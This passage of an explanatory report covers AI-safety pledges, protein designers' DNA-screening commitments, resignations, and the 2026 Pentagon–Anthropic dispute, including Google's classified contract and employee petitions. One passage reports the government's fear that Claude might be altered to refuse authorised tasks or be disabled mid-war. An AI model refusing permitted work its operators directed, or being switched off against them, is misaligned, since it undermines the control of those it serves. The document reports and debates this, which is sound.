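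An individual engineer has even less effect. Geoff Penington of OpenAI signed the July letter and commented that, after once wishing big improvements in training were easier to find, "right now I kind of wish it was harder". If Penington stopped looking for them, colleagues would continue. On this view, it is better to use a famous name or an insider's credibility to change public opinion and the law, as most of the signers in Struckman and Kupiec's study were trying to do. President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety the next month. The letters may have helped, but ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject.

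The argument is good, but it only justifies not slowing down alone. A company could promise to stop when its main rivals verifiably stop, and would give up nothing until they did. Such a promise would make the treaty easier to negotiate, since governments would know which companies would accept it. None of the six statements includes such a promise. Other kinds of restraint do not depend on rivals. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, wanted to begin with more openness about how companies train models and use them internally, which any company could do now.

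OpenAI has also promised in its safety policy to stop development on its own in some circumstances. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* site quotes a rule for models with a critical level of hacking ability, under which the company will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the Hugging Face break-in, several outside experts told Fortune that the models might have crossed that threshold. When Nolan wrote about the July letter, OpenAI had not confirmed whether they had crossed it. The company said it had deactivated the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI's promise is more demanding than anything in the six statements, but the company decides for itself whether the condition has been met.

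### What the protein designers promised

AI can now design proteins that do not exist in nature, which may lead to new vaccines and, some scientists fear, new toxins. On 8 March 2024, at a conference in Boston, more than 90 researchers in the field released commitments about their own conduct, according to Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024). Work on the commitments had begun the previous October at a safety meeting organised by the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington. The institute's director, David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize later in 2024, signed them.

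Some of the promises are vague. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* quotes a promise to avoid research "likely to cause overall harm". Others are much more precise. The signers promised to evaluate the risks of new AI models for protein design, to report research practices that concern them, and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

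The signers made the promise about DNA because a protein designed on a computer cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it, which normally starts with ordering DNA that encodes it. They called DNA manufacture "a key biosecurity checkpoint", in a passage quoted by The Decoder. The promise can be checked against paperwork, as could the Berkeley computer scientists' refusal of missile defence money in 1985. A laboratory manager can find the supplier on an invoice and check whether it screens its orders.

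The promise was also fairly easy to make. A laboratory that already bought from a supplier that screens orders didn't have to change anything, and one that switched would not fall behind its rivals. The signers lead their own research teams, so they can decide where to buy DNA. An engineer at an AI company has no comparable control over which models the company trains, but she could promise to report failed safety tests, because she does control that.

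The promise does little to stop a determined criminal, who would not sign it. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that about 80 per cent of commercial suppliers would have to screen orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. It argues that two decades of voluntary measures have not achieved enough, and cites tests in which people obtained hazardous sequences from suppliers that screened badly or not at all. Responsible customers can give suppliers a commercial reason to screen, but only a legal requirement would compel those that prefer to sell to everyone.

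The law has not been dependable either. Biden's executive order directed federal agencies to require the researchers they fund to buy from suppliers that screen orders, which is nearly the same rule as the scientists' promise. The new administration rescinded the order in January 2025, according to the Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*. The scientists' promise did not depend on the order, so it still bound them. People who rely only on legislation tend to overlook this advantage of personal commitments.

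The organisers have done more follow-up work than those behind most pledges. Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) reported 154 signers a week after the launch, and the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* now reports over 170. In January 2025, scientists and policy experts at a *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* recommended ways to make DNA screening work against AI-designed sequences. The signers had also agreed to review the commitments regularly. But nobody seems to have published an audit of the signers' DNA orders or a count of the concerns they have reported.

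### Warnings as evidence in court

Others can use a warning against the people who signed it, even though they made no promise. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, a US consumer group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

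Such warnings help plaintiffs show that a company knew of a danger. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement about extinction, so their companies can hardly call the risk a fantasy. The companies can still argue that a warning about the whole industry is not an admission about their own products, and that their leaders acted responsibly by asking for regulation. Under California's main unfair competition law, private plaintiffs also generally have to show that they have already lost money or property, which is difficult when the harm they fear most lies in the future.

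The suit could also discourage executives from speaking candidly about AI risk. Meta's executives did not sign the extinction statement, and plaintiffs have less to quote against a company whose leaders never warned anyone. If the case goes well for the nonprofits, lawyers at every AI company may advise executives not to sign the next statement. A promise to take particular precautions might then be safer to sign than a warning, since a company that kept the promise could cite its record in its defence.

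### Resignations over AI risk

Some employees have resigned, which none of the statements required. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned and published his letter to colleagues. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions. He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular commitment. The same week Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced in *The New York Times* that she had left because the company was introducing advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that OpenAI would use what people had confided to the chatbot to manipulate them. Other employees resigned that year over military contracts.

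There seems to be no reliable count of people who left AI companies over safety in 2026, partly because many give no public reason. Confidentiality agreements may keep others quiet. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let employees raise concerns without retaliation, as the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signers, had left OpenAI that spring and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back departing employees' shares.

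The argument that individual restraint achieves little applies to resignations too. Anthropic and OpenAI could replace Sharma and Hitzig, and neither resignation is known to have changed a decision about a model. But someone who gives up a well-paid job shows the public that she is sincere, though she may still be wrong about the risk. Thousands of people signed the pause letter without giving anything up, and at least one of them had not read all of it.

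## Employees and the Pentagon's AI contracts in 2026

The employees who resigned over military contracts in 2026 objected to terms that the Pentagon had begun to demand that January. On 9 January the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. The instruction appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By 1 May eight companies had agreed to supply AI for the military's classified networks. Anthropic had refused the new term, and the Pentagon was removing the company's models.

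### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic set looser usage limits for military customers than for the public. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

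In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. The company gave up most of them and kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a long email exchange with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought surveillance law was out of date because legislators had written it without AI in mind. For example, US authorities can lawfully buy personal data from commercial brokers, and an AI system can combine millions of pieces of this data into detailed profiles. The Pentagon could therefore promise to act lawfully and still do much of what Anthropic feared.

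Amodei considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and said publicly that some uses were beyond what "today's technology can safely and reliably do". A sufficiently reliable model would resolve this objection but not the moral one in the 2018 pledge, so Anthropic's position was closer to Ronald Arkin's.

The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not alter a model or switch it off after delivery, so it relied on the Pentagon to comply.

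### From ultimatum to court

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep hostile actors from sabotaging military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. These threats seem contradictory, because the first would treat Anthropic as a likely saboteur and the second would treat it as essential to national security.

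On 26 February, Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then announced that no firm doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. His formal designation of 3 March was narrower and excluded the company from contracts involving national security systems. On 4 March, Michael was still sending Amodei new contract language, with the comment "I think we are very close here".

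Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin first ruled for the company on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, and gave her full decision on 27 August. She held that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and that Hegseth had no power to forbid contractors from doing business with the company. She also said that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from any supplier it chose.

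The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other law. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

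### Why the Pentagon rejects suppliers' limits

Hegseth publicly accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. Defenders of military work had said much the same about Google's engineers in 2018. Amodei wrote that he agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. That principle is a good reason to stop buying from a company whose terms are unacceptable, but it does not explain why an unrelated contractor should have to stop using Claude for its payroll.

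Michael's practical complaint is stronger. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. No commander under attack would want to wait for a software company's permission. The call could only have loosened the rule, since the contract would have forbidden the use without it, but the commander would still have been barred from that use unless the company agreed. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) made the general argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objected to a supplier of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

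The government also said that it could no longer trust the model itself. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The government's lawyers later backed away from this claim in California, where Anthropic had shown that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon is running it. The majority in Washington relied instead on the fear that the company "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had described the technology as "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

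Tampering during training is easier to imagine than a remote off switch, because Anthropic trains each new version and nobody can fully inspect the result. But the same is true of every large model the Pentagon buys, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than the others. Anthropic differed from its competitors mainly because it had publicly disagreed with the Pentagon. Critics of missile defence in the 1980s had risked only research grants, whereas Anthropic told the court in Washington that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Any company deciding in March or April whether to accept the Pentagon's terms would have considered that risk.

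### The companies that accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It had said publicly that it supported Anthropic's red lines and maintained that its contract protected them. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater". Some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Nolan reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Elon Musk's xAI also accepted "all lawful use".

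News of Google's classified deal came out two months later, on 28 April, and the company told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. Google could also argue that its competitors had accepted similar terms and that refusing them might create serious legal and business risks, which was a reasonable fear after what had happened to Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon named Google among the eight companies with agreements for classified networks.

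### What Google's contract forbids

Reports differ on whether Google's contract restricts autonomous weapons. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, relying on a single anonymous source quoted by The Information, said the contract allows use for "any lawful government purpose" with no exceptions. Nolan's account a few days later quotes language saying that Google's technology is not meant for two purposes and "should not be used for" them. One is mass surveillance inside the United States, and the other is autonomous weapons that people do not appropriately oversee and control.

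Both accounts may be accurate. The contract apparently mentions the two uses, but experts told Nolan that it does not enforceably oblige the Pentagon to avoid them. The word "should", here as in the pledges, is weaker than a promise. The table compares what the main suppliers have reportedly agreed to.

| Supplier | Autonomous weapons | Mass surveillance of Americans | Does the limit bind the Pentagon? |
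|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the designation | Forbidden | Forbidden | Yes, though Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude |
| OpenAI | OpenAI says the contract protects this red line; some analysts see wide loopholes | Seems to rule out certain kinds | Partly, judging by the portion OpenAI has published |
| Google | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight | "Should not be used" | No, according to legal experts |
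| xAI | No limit reported | No limit reported | There is no known limit |

The binding parts of Google's contract mostly favour the government. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google has to remove any technical safeguard in the model that stops the government from doing something lawful. The small portion of OpenAI's contract that the company has published seems to contain no such duty, but unpublished clauses could weaken the assurances in that portion.

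Even if the sentence on weapons were binding, it would leave a lot open to interpretation. A gun turret that chooses its own targets while a soldier watches might count as having "appropriate" oversight. The Pentagon's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department can rewrite that policy at any time.

A Google DeepMind researcher, whom Nolan does not name, said that models such as Gemini are still too slow and too large to run on a drone, so drones controlled by these models are probably not the immediate danger. The researcher worried more about the precedent, because once companies hand over general-purpose models with few conditions, they will find it hard to add conditions for later, more capable ones. In the meantime, the Pentagon can use the models to sort intelligence or suggest targets. The sentence on autonomous weapons does not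 cover that work as long as a person approves each strike.

### What employees signed

Employees at Google and OpenAI tried to prevent these deals with four texts, beginning in the last week of February.

The first, "We Will Not Be Divided", was an open letter from staff at Google and OpenAI. It called on the companies' leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing what Anthropic had refused. By the evening of 26 February, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI had signed, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. The Google signatories were equivalent to under one in a thousand of the nearly 200,000 people its parent company then employed.

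The signers thought that the Pentagon was using each company's fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Like the organisers of the 2023 extinction statement, the organisers wanted to create common knowledge. This required a credible list, so they verified each signature, and they said they had no ties to any AI company or political group. Signers could still keep their names off the public list. Verification can show a rival's staff that anonymous supporters are real, but outsiders cannot later ask those supporters what they did.

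A second letter, from Google DeepMind research scientist Alex Turner to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was signed by about 250 colleagues within a day or two. The letter was internal, but The New York Times obtained it, and *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) repeats the lines the newspaper printed. The signers asked Dean to "do everything in your power" to stop any deal that crossed the red lines. Unlike the president of KAIST in 2018, Dean could not give the assurance himself and could only press the executives who negotiated the contract.

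Employees of OpenAI and Google filed the third text, a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit, at the court in Washington on 13 March "in their personal capacities". Dean signed it too, at Turner's request. The signers asked nothing of their own employers in the brief, but signing it still took some courage because they were publicly backing a competitor against a government that their companies wanted as a customer.

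On 27 April, Google staff published a letter urging their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. Early counts of its signatures range from 560 to just over 600, and the letter later collected about a thousand. Google signed the contract within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The article's title comes from the reaction of Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher.

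All three letters are petitions, and their signers did not say what they would do if the company ignored them. The "Never Again" signers of 2016, by contrast, had promised to resign in some circumstances. The April letter showed Pichai that several hundred people disapproved, but he could not tell from it how many would leave. Many people would presumably not have signed a letter that included a threat. Because the letter contained none, signers who stayed at Google after the deal did not break any promise they had made in it.

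### Did the letters have any effect?

The letters failed in their main aim. Google signed, and its reported terms are weaker than those OpenAI accepted in February. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

Some evidence suggests that the employees made the deal harder to reach. In March, The New York Times reported that Pentagon officials were wary of Google because of the 2018 protest against Project Maven and the employees' court brief. Turner also believes he may have made the Pentagon more hesitant. But the hesitation lasted only a few weeks after the report, and Google and the Pentagon may have had other reasons for taking longer than OpenAI did.

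The Pentagon's wariness could have made Google's contract worse from the employees' point of view. A customer that fears a staff revolt has good reason to insist that the supplier have no veto over how its product is used and adjust its safeguards on request. The government reasoned this way about Anthropic, though no official is on record as doing so about Google.

OpenAI's promise to renegotiate is the clearest concession anyone won, but its employees were only part of the pressure. Customers were leaving at the same time, and the chief executive's apology to the public suggests the company was thinking of them too.

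Timing and secrecy also made the petitions less likely to succeed. "We Will Not Be Divided" was the only one of the four texts that tried to get rival companies to refuse together, which might have left the Pentagon short of alternatives. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon a day later. By the time Google's staff wrote to Pichai, the Pentagon already had other suppliers, so a refusal would have kept Google's staff out of the work but deprived the military of little. The anonymous researcher told Nolan that many colleagues knew of neither the contract nor the letter, because Google had not announced the deal internally. Staff had to learn of the contract from the press, which made it harder to organise against.

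### Resignations

Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he left Google DeepMind on 9 June because of the contract. René Mayrhofer, an Android security specialist, also resigned from Google over its military work. According to EconoTimes, the BBC reported in October that other staff had left or were preparing to leave. There is no public count of these departures.

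The best documented case that autumn is Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind who resigned in the third week of October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she joined in 2023 to work on AI for routing electricity more efficiently through the grid. She began to doubt her role when she learned of Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government. She stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned about six months later.

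Liguori is not known to have built anything specific to weapons, but her objection went beyond her own work. She wrote to colleagues that she no longer expected the company's technology to have "a net positive impact on society", and that racing to deploy general-purpose AI agents in today's world was a terrible idea. She told Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that she had felt too ashamed to keep working for Google.

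One practical result of her departure was that Liguori published DeepMind's employment agreement for researchers, which forbids them to disparage the company for life. She could find no other leading AI developer with such a strict clause. According to Steinhorn, the company is now considering amending existing contracts. This would not change what the Pentagon may do with Gemini, but it could let engineers tell the public when they leave because they think the company has broken its word about weapons. The clause may be one reason so few of those who left have been named.

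### The union at Google DeepMind

Some of Liguori's colleagues want a way to refuse military work without resigning. In May, DeepMind staff in Britain began trying to form what would be the first union at a leading AI developer, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. They chose the Communication Workers Union and Unite to represent them. Talks about voluntary recognition went badly. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union said that management had treated the talks as an "administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google DeepMind says it has acted in good faith from the outset.

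Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that settles disputes over union recognition. They asked it to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot, whose result would bind the company. The ballot would cover between 1,000 and 1,200 London employees. By early December the organisers expected a vote soon.

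The organisers want a collective agreement that lets staff refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, especially technology that would allow armies to automate killing. The right would come with the job, so an engineer could use it without having signed anything or being ready to leave. That would be a stronger position than any of the 2026 petitioners had. It would also improve on the transfers Microsoft offered objectors in 2018, which depended on the company's goodwill.

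Management replies that staff can bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, and cannot use a union to decide which contracts or technologies they work on. British law partly supports this argument. A union that wins recognition through the committee can insist on negotiating about pay, hours and holidays, but needs the employer's agreement to negotiate about anything else. The union could still call a strike, but the law protects strikes over employment and generally does not protect political ones. Demanding the right to decline particular duties would probably be legally safer than demanding that Google stop working with the Pentagon.

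The London staff may have more bargaining power than technology workers elsewhere. Steinhorn's sources say DeepMind has made no layoffs in years because its researchers are so hard to replace. Liguori argues that systems like Gemini need constant maintenance and that their makers "cannot afford strikes". Liguori and the organisers have an interest in saying the staff hold this power. They also think the advantage may be temporary, since companies could soon claim that AI can do the researchers' work.

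A right of refusal would be hard to use where so many engineers work on the same general-purpose model. But Google's contract creates at least one task that an engineer could identify and decline, which is changing the model's safety filters when the government asks. Under the agreement the organisers want, a London engineer could refuse to do this and keep her job, although Google could then give the task to a colleague in California.

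## What signers of the 2018 pledge did when it was tested

Some of the executives whom Google's employees hoped to persuade in 2026 had already signed the 2018 pledge. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Jeff Dean each promised to "neither participate in nor support" making, selling or using lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind also signed as an organisation, and Elon Musk signed as an individual.

Nobody monitors the pledge's 5,218 signers, and it is unknown how most of them have behaved. Reporters have written about what a few prominent signers or their companies did once the Pentagon started buying AI on a large scale.

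### Elon Musk and the drone swarm contest

In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a six-month, $100 million contest for software that lets a commander direct a swarm of drones by voice. The drones in a military swarm have to share information and adapt to one another, unlike those in light shows, which mostly follow pre-programmed routes under central control (DroneDJ, 2026). The early phases of the five-phase contest involve only code, while later ones use real drones and include "target-related awareness and sharing" and eventually "launch to termination". According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, the Pentagon says the later phases include acquiring targets and ultimately engaging them.

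Musk's SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI entered a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone technology. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) called this a "potentially controversial departure" for Musk, who had earlier argued against making "new tools for killing people". The two companies are reportedly working together on the entire project. OpenAI, participating through a partner, has limited its contribution to functions such as voice control, and says its technology will not operate the drone swarm, integrate weapons or select targets.

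Musk signed the pledge as an individual, so a SpaceX engineer who works on the contest hasn't broken a promise unless she signed too. But Musk runs both companies, so he can hardly disclaim their decision to compete.

Whether such a swarm is a lethal autonomous weapon depends on the commander's order. The pledge plainly covers a swarm that is told to clear a valley and chooses whom to kill, because no person decides on each attack. If the commander instead picks out one truck and orders the drones to destroy it, a person has decided on that attack. The published descriptions of the contest do not show which kind of order the Pentagon has in mind. Several defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate commands and not control how the drones behave.

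Musk could also point out that Anthropic submitted a proposal, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported. Anthropic was then fighting to keep its contractual ban on lethal autonomous warfare, so it presumably believed a company could enter the contest without building such weapons. But Musk promised more than Anthropic's contract required, because he said he would not "support" the weapons at all. That promise is hard to reconcile with helping to build a swarm from the first line of code to the engagement of targets.

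This is the clearest apparent breach by a well-known signer, though nobody has shown that Musk's companies built a swarm that picks its own human targets. The contest's outcome does not seem to be public, and Musk does not seem to have explained how his entry fits the pledge or said that he no longer stands by it.

### Google leaves the same contest

Google also entered the Pentagon's drone swarm contest, and its proposal advanced. On 11 February it told the government that it was withdrawing. Google officially blamed a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites internal records showing that the decision followed an ethics review.

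So Google acted more consistently with the pledge than Musk did, although only its subsidiary DeepMind is known to have signed. Google had deleted its ban on weapons a year earlier, so the reviewers could not have relied on that rule. Nothing public suggests that they considered DeepMind's signature.

On 27 April 2026, eleven weeks after leaving the contest, Google signed a deal letting the Pentagon use its models for classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* concludes from the two decisions that Google will sell the military access to a general-purpose model but will not build a particular weapon for it. The distinction is real, and many AI researchers seem to make a similar one about their own work, but it offers less protection on a classified network, where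 Google cannot see what anyone asks the model to do. The Pentagon or one of its contractors could, for example, use Gemini to help write the swarm software that Google had declined to write.

### The signers at Google DeepMind

Google signed the classified contract, but DeepMind builds Gemini, the model Google is supplying. DeepMind's signature on the pledge could not bind its owner, but it could have obliged DeepMind to object, or to stop work on a version meant for weapons. There is no public record of DeepMind doing either as an organisation. Few readers of the pledge would think it lapsed when Google merged DeepMind with another of its AI research groups in 2023, though a lawyer might argue that today's Google DeepMind is not quite the organisation that signed.

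Hassabis ran DeepMind when Google signed the contract. He had also co-written the 2025 post announcing Google's revised AI principles, which no longer ruled out weapons. An interviewer later asked whether he had compromised on the military use of DeepMind's technology. Hassabis said no, arguing that the world had become more dangerous and democratic values could no longer be taken for granted. He added, "Nothing's changed about our principles", and said their core was that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

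Turner, the DeepMind researcher who resigned over the contract, objects that Hassabis could not both remove the prohibitions and say that nothing had changed. Hassabis might answer that the underlying principle was always to weigh benefits against harms, and that the prohibitions only applied it. That answer would make his position on the pledge harder to defend, because signers agreed that a machine should "never" decide to kill, whatever the benefits. Someone who weighs the benefits and harms of each use could approve an autonomous weapon that saved enough lives.

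Less is known about the other signers at Google. Legg is DeepMind's chief scientist for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). Turner also names Raia Hadsell, a vice president of research, and Jay Yagnik, who leads large parts of Google's AI work. Any of them may have objected privately. Dean is the only Google executive known to have taken a public position. He posted on social media against using AI for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, and signed the court brief supporting Anthropic.

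### Mustafa Suleyman and a smaller company

WHYY named Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's third founder, among the pledge's backers in 2018. He now heads Microsoft's AI division. Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, listing Microsoft and SpaceX among the companies that support the armed forces "for all lawful use cases". Microsoft, unlike Google, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit.

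Suleyman does not run Microsoft, so his signature did not commit the company. The pledge could oblige him to keep his own division out of autonomous weapons, and perhaps to refuse to let Microsoft use the division's models in them. It is not publicly clear whether the military uses those models or whether he had any say in the Pentagon agreement, so there is too little evidence to judge whether he kept the pledge.

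Clearpath, the Canadian robot maker, signed as a company. Its co-founder Ryan Gariepy told Conn in 2018 that autonomous weapons were a "clear and present danger" to people in every country. He urged governments to invest in systems that make people healthier and safer rather than "systems whose sole use is the deployment of lethal force". A general-purpose model has other uses, so it would never meet that description. Clearpath's 2022 promise with five other robot makers suggests that it still held broadly the same view. Rockwell Automation, a much larger American company that had not signed the pledge, bought Clearpath in 2023, and nothing in the pledge obliges a signatory's buyer to honor it.

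### Alex Turner's attempt to make signers act

Turner spent much of early 2026 trying to get signers to act on their pledge, and he published his account in July. It is a rare account of someone invoking the pledge inside a company, but it comes from one participant, and he warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations. He does not quote private remarks without permission and says little about what people told him. None of the signers he criticises seems to have replied publicly.

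In January federal officers killed two people, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject. Turner thought it would not much care if a hundred ordinary engineers resigned, but would care about losing a few people it could not replace. When the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became public in February, he turned to military contracts and concentrated on Dean, Google's chief scientist and one of the leaders of its Gemini project.

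The petition to Dean was meant to show him that he had support. Turner also found several senior employees who indicated they would take a stand if Dean did. But Turner did not want the plan to depend on them, because Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could break up a group by offering some of its members large bonuses to stay. The others would then be unsure who was still willing to leave. Turner reasoned that when Dean promised in 2018 not to support the weapons, he had in effect agreed to resign.

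Turner wanted Dean to have something specific to ask for, so he spent his holiday drafting a 25-page framework for military contracts. Its main provisions were these:

- Nobody could use Google's AI in a system that selects and attacks targets without appropriate human control over each engagement. The rule covered components as well as complete targeting systems, and a neutral auditor would check compliance.
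- Nobody could use it to turn bulk data into profiles of people who were not already under investigation.
- The chief scientist would appoint seven senior staff to review military contracts. Executives could overrule them, but all AI employees would learn of it from a yearly report.
- Google would not accept "all lawful use" as a standard. If a customer demanded it, Google would ask for the legal memoranda behind each intended use and turn down any use that broke its rules.

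The framework's rule on targeting is much stricter than the sentence in the contract Google eventually signed. It requires control over each engagement, and someone outside the Pentagon would check compliance. But the pledge covers the development of autonomous weapons, and the framework does not restrict research and development. Google could therefore have adopted all 25 pages and still had a project that a signer had promised not to support.

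Over lunch on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the framework. Some of their junior colleagues seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months, and the senior staff never gave him one. Google signed its contract before the end of April. Turner wrote "Shameful" in a post on X that Fortune (2026) quoted.

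He concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his framework and xAI would have supplied its models anyway. He hoped that Google would then walk away, and that an early show of independence might bring OpenAI and Anthropic into a coalition. Google might have suffered serious consequences for that, given what the government was doing to Anthropic at the time.

Turner also guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because a threat from someone so important would have won at least one binding limit. This inference is weak, because Pichai could have judged that offending the government was worse than losing Dean, or that Dean was bluffing.

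### Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio

Turner also sought help outside Google. On 25 February, two days before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, he was in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Stuart Russell helped found. He asked Yoshua Bengio for a statement supporting Anthropic and opposing unregulated autonomous weapons. Bengio's office soon declined without giving a reason.

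Russell was more receptive. According to Turner, Russell agreed to seek a statement from the association and to try to bring in Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. On stage that day, Russell called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic an "extortion racket" and said that a company's right to refuse a sale, without the threat of economic destruction, "ought to be protected". But when asked about Google and OpenAI, he said it seemed to be "up to them" whether they took the same stand. Turner was surprised that Russell, who had campaigned against these weapons for a decade, did not urge the two companies to refuse.

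The association had told the audience it would ask its members for their opinion. Turner paid $75 to join so that he could vote, but the poll never took place and no statement followed. The association's interim director, Mark Nitzberg, gave him changing reasons and eventually stopped answering. Russell had said only that they would try to hold a poll "if we have time". That caveat excuses Russell for missing the Friday deadline, but the association still had another two months before Google signed.

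Neither Russell nor Bengio broke the 2018 pledge. Its signers promised to have no part in autonomous weapons, and nobody accuses these two of working on any. Signers did not promise to speak out whenever a company or government moved towards such weapons, as the "Never Again" signers of 2016 had promised to do about misuses of data. Turner's disappointment is understandable, since both men had signed a call for international red lines only five months earlier, but it concerns their reputation as campaigners, not whether they kept the pledge.

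### Does supplying a general-purpose model count as support?

Turner makes a more serious charge against the signers at Google. He argues that they are building the best AI they can for a military that wants to put AI in lethal autonomous weapons, and that their company has given up its right to forbid that use. He concludes that anyone who chooses to stay and keep building it is supporting the development of those weapons.

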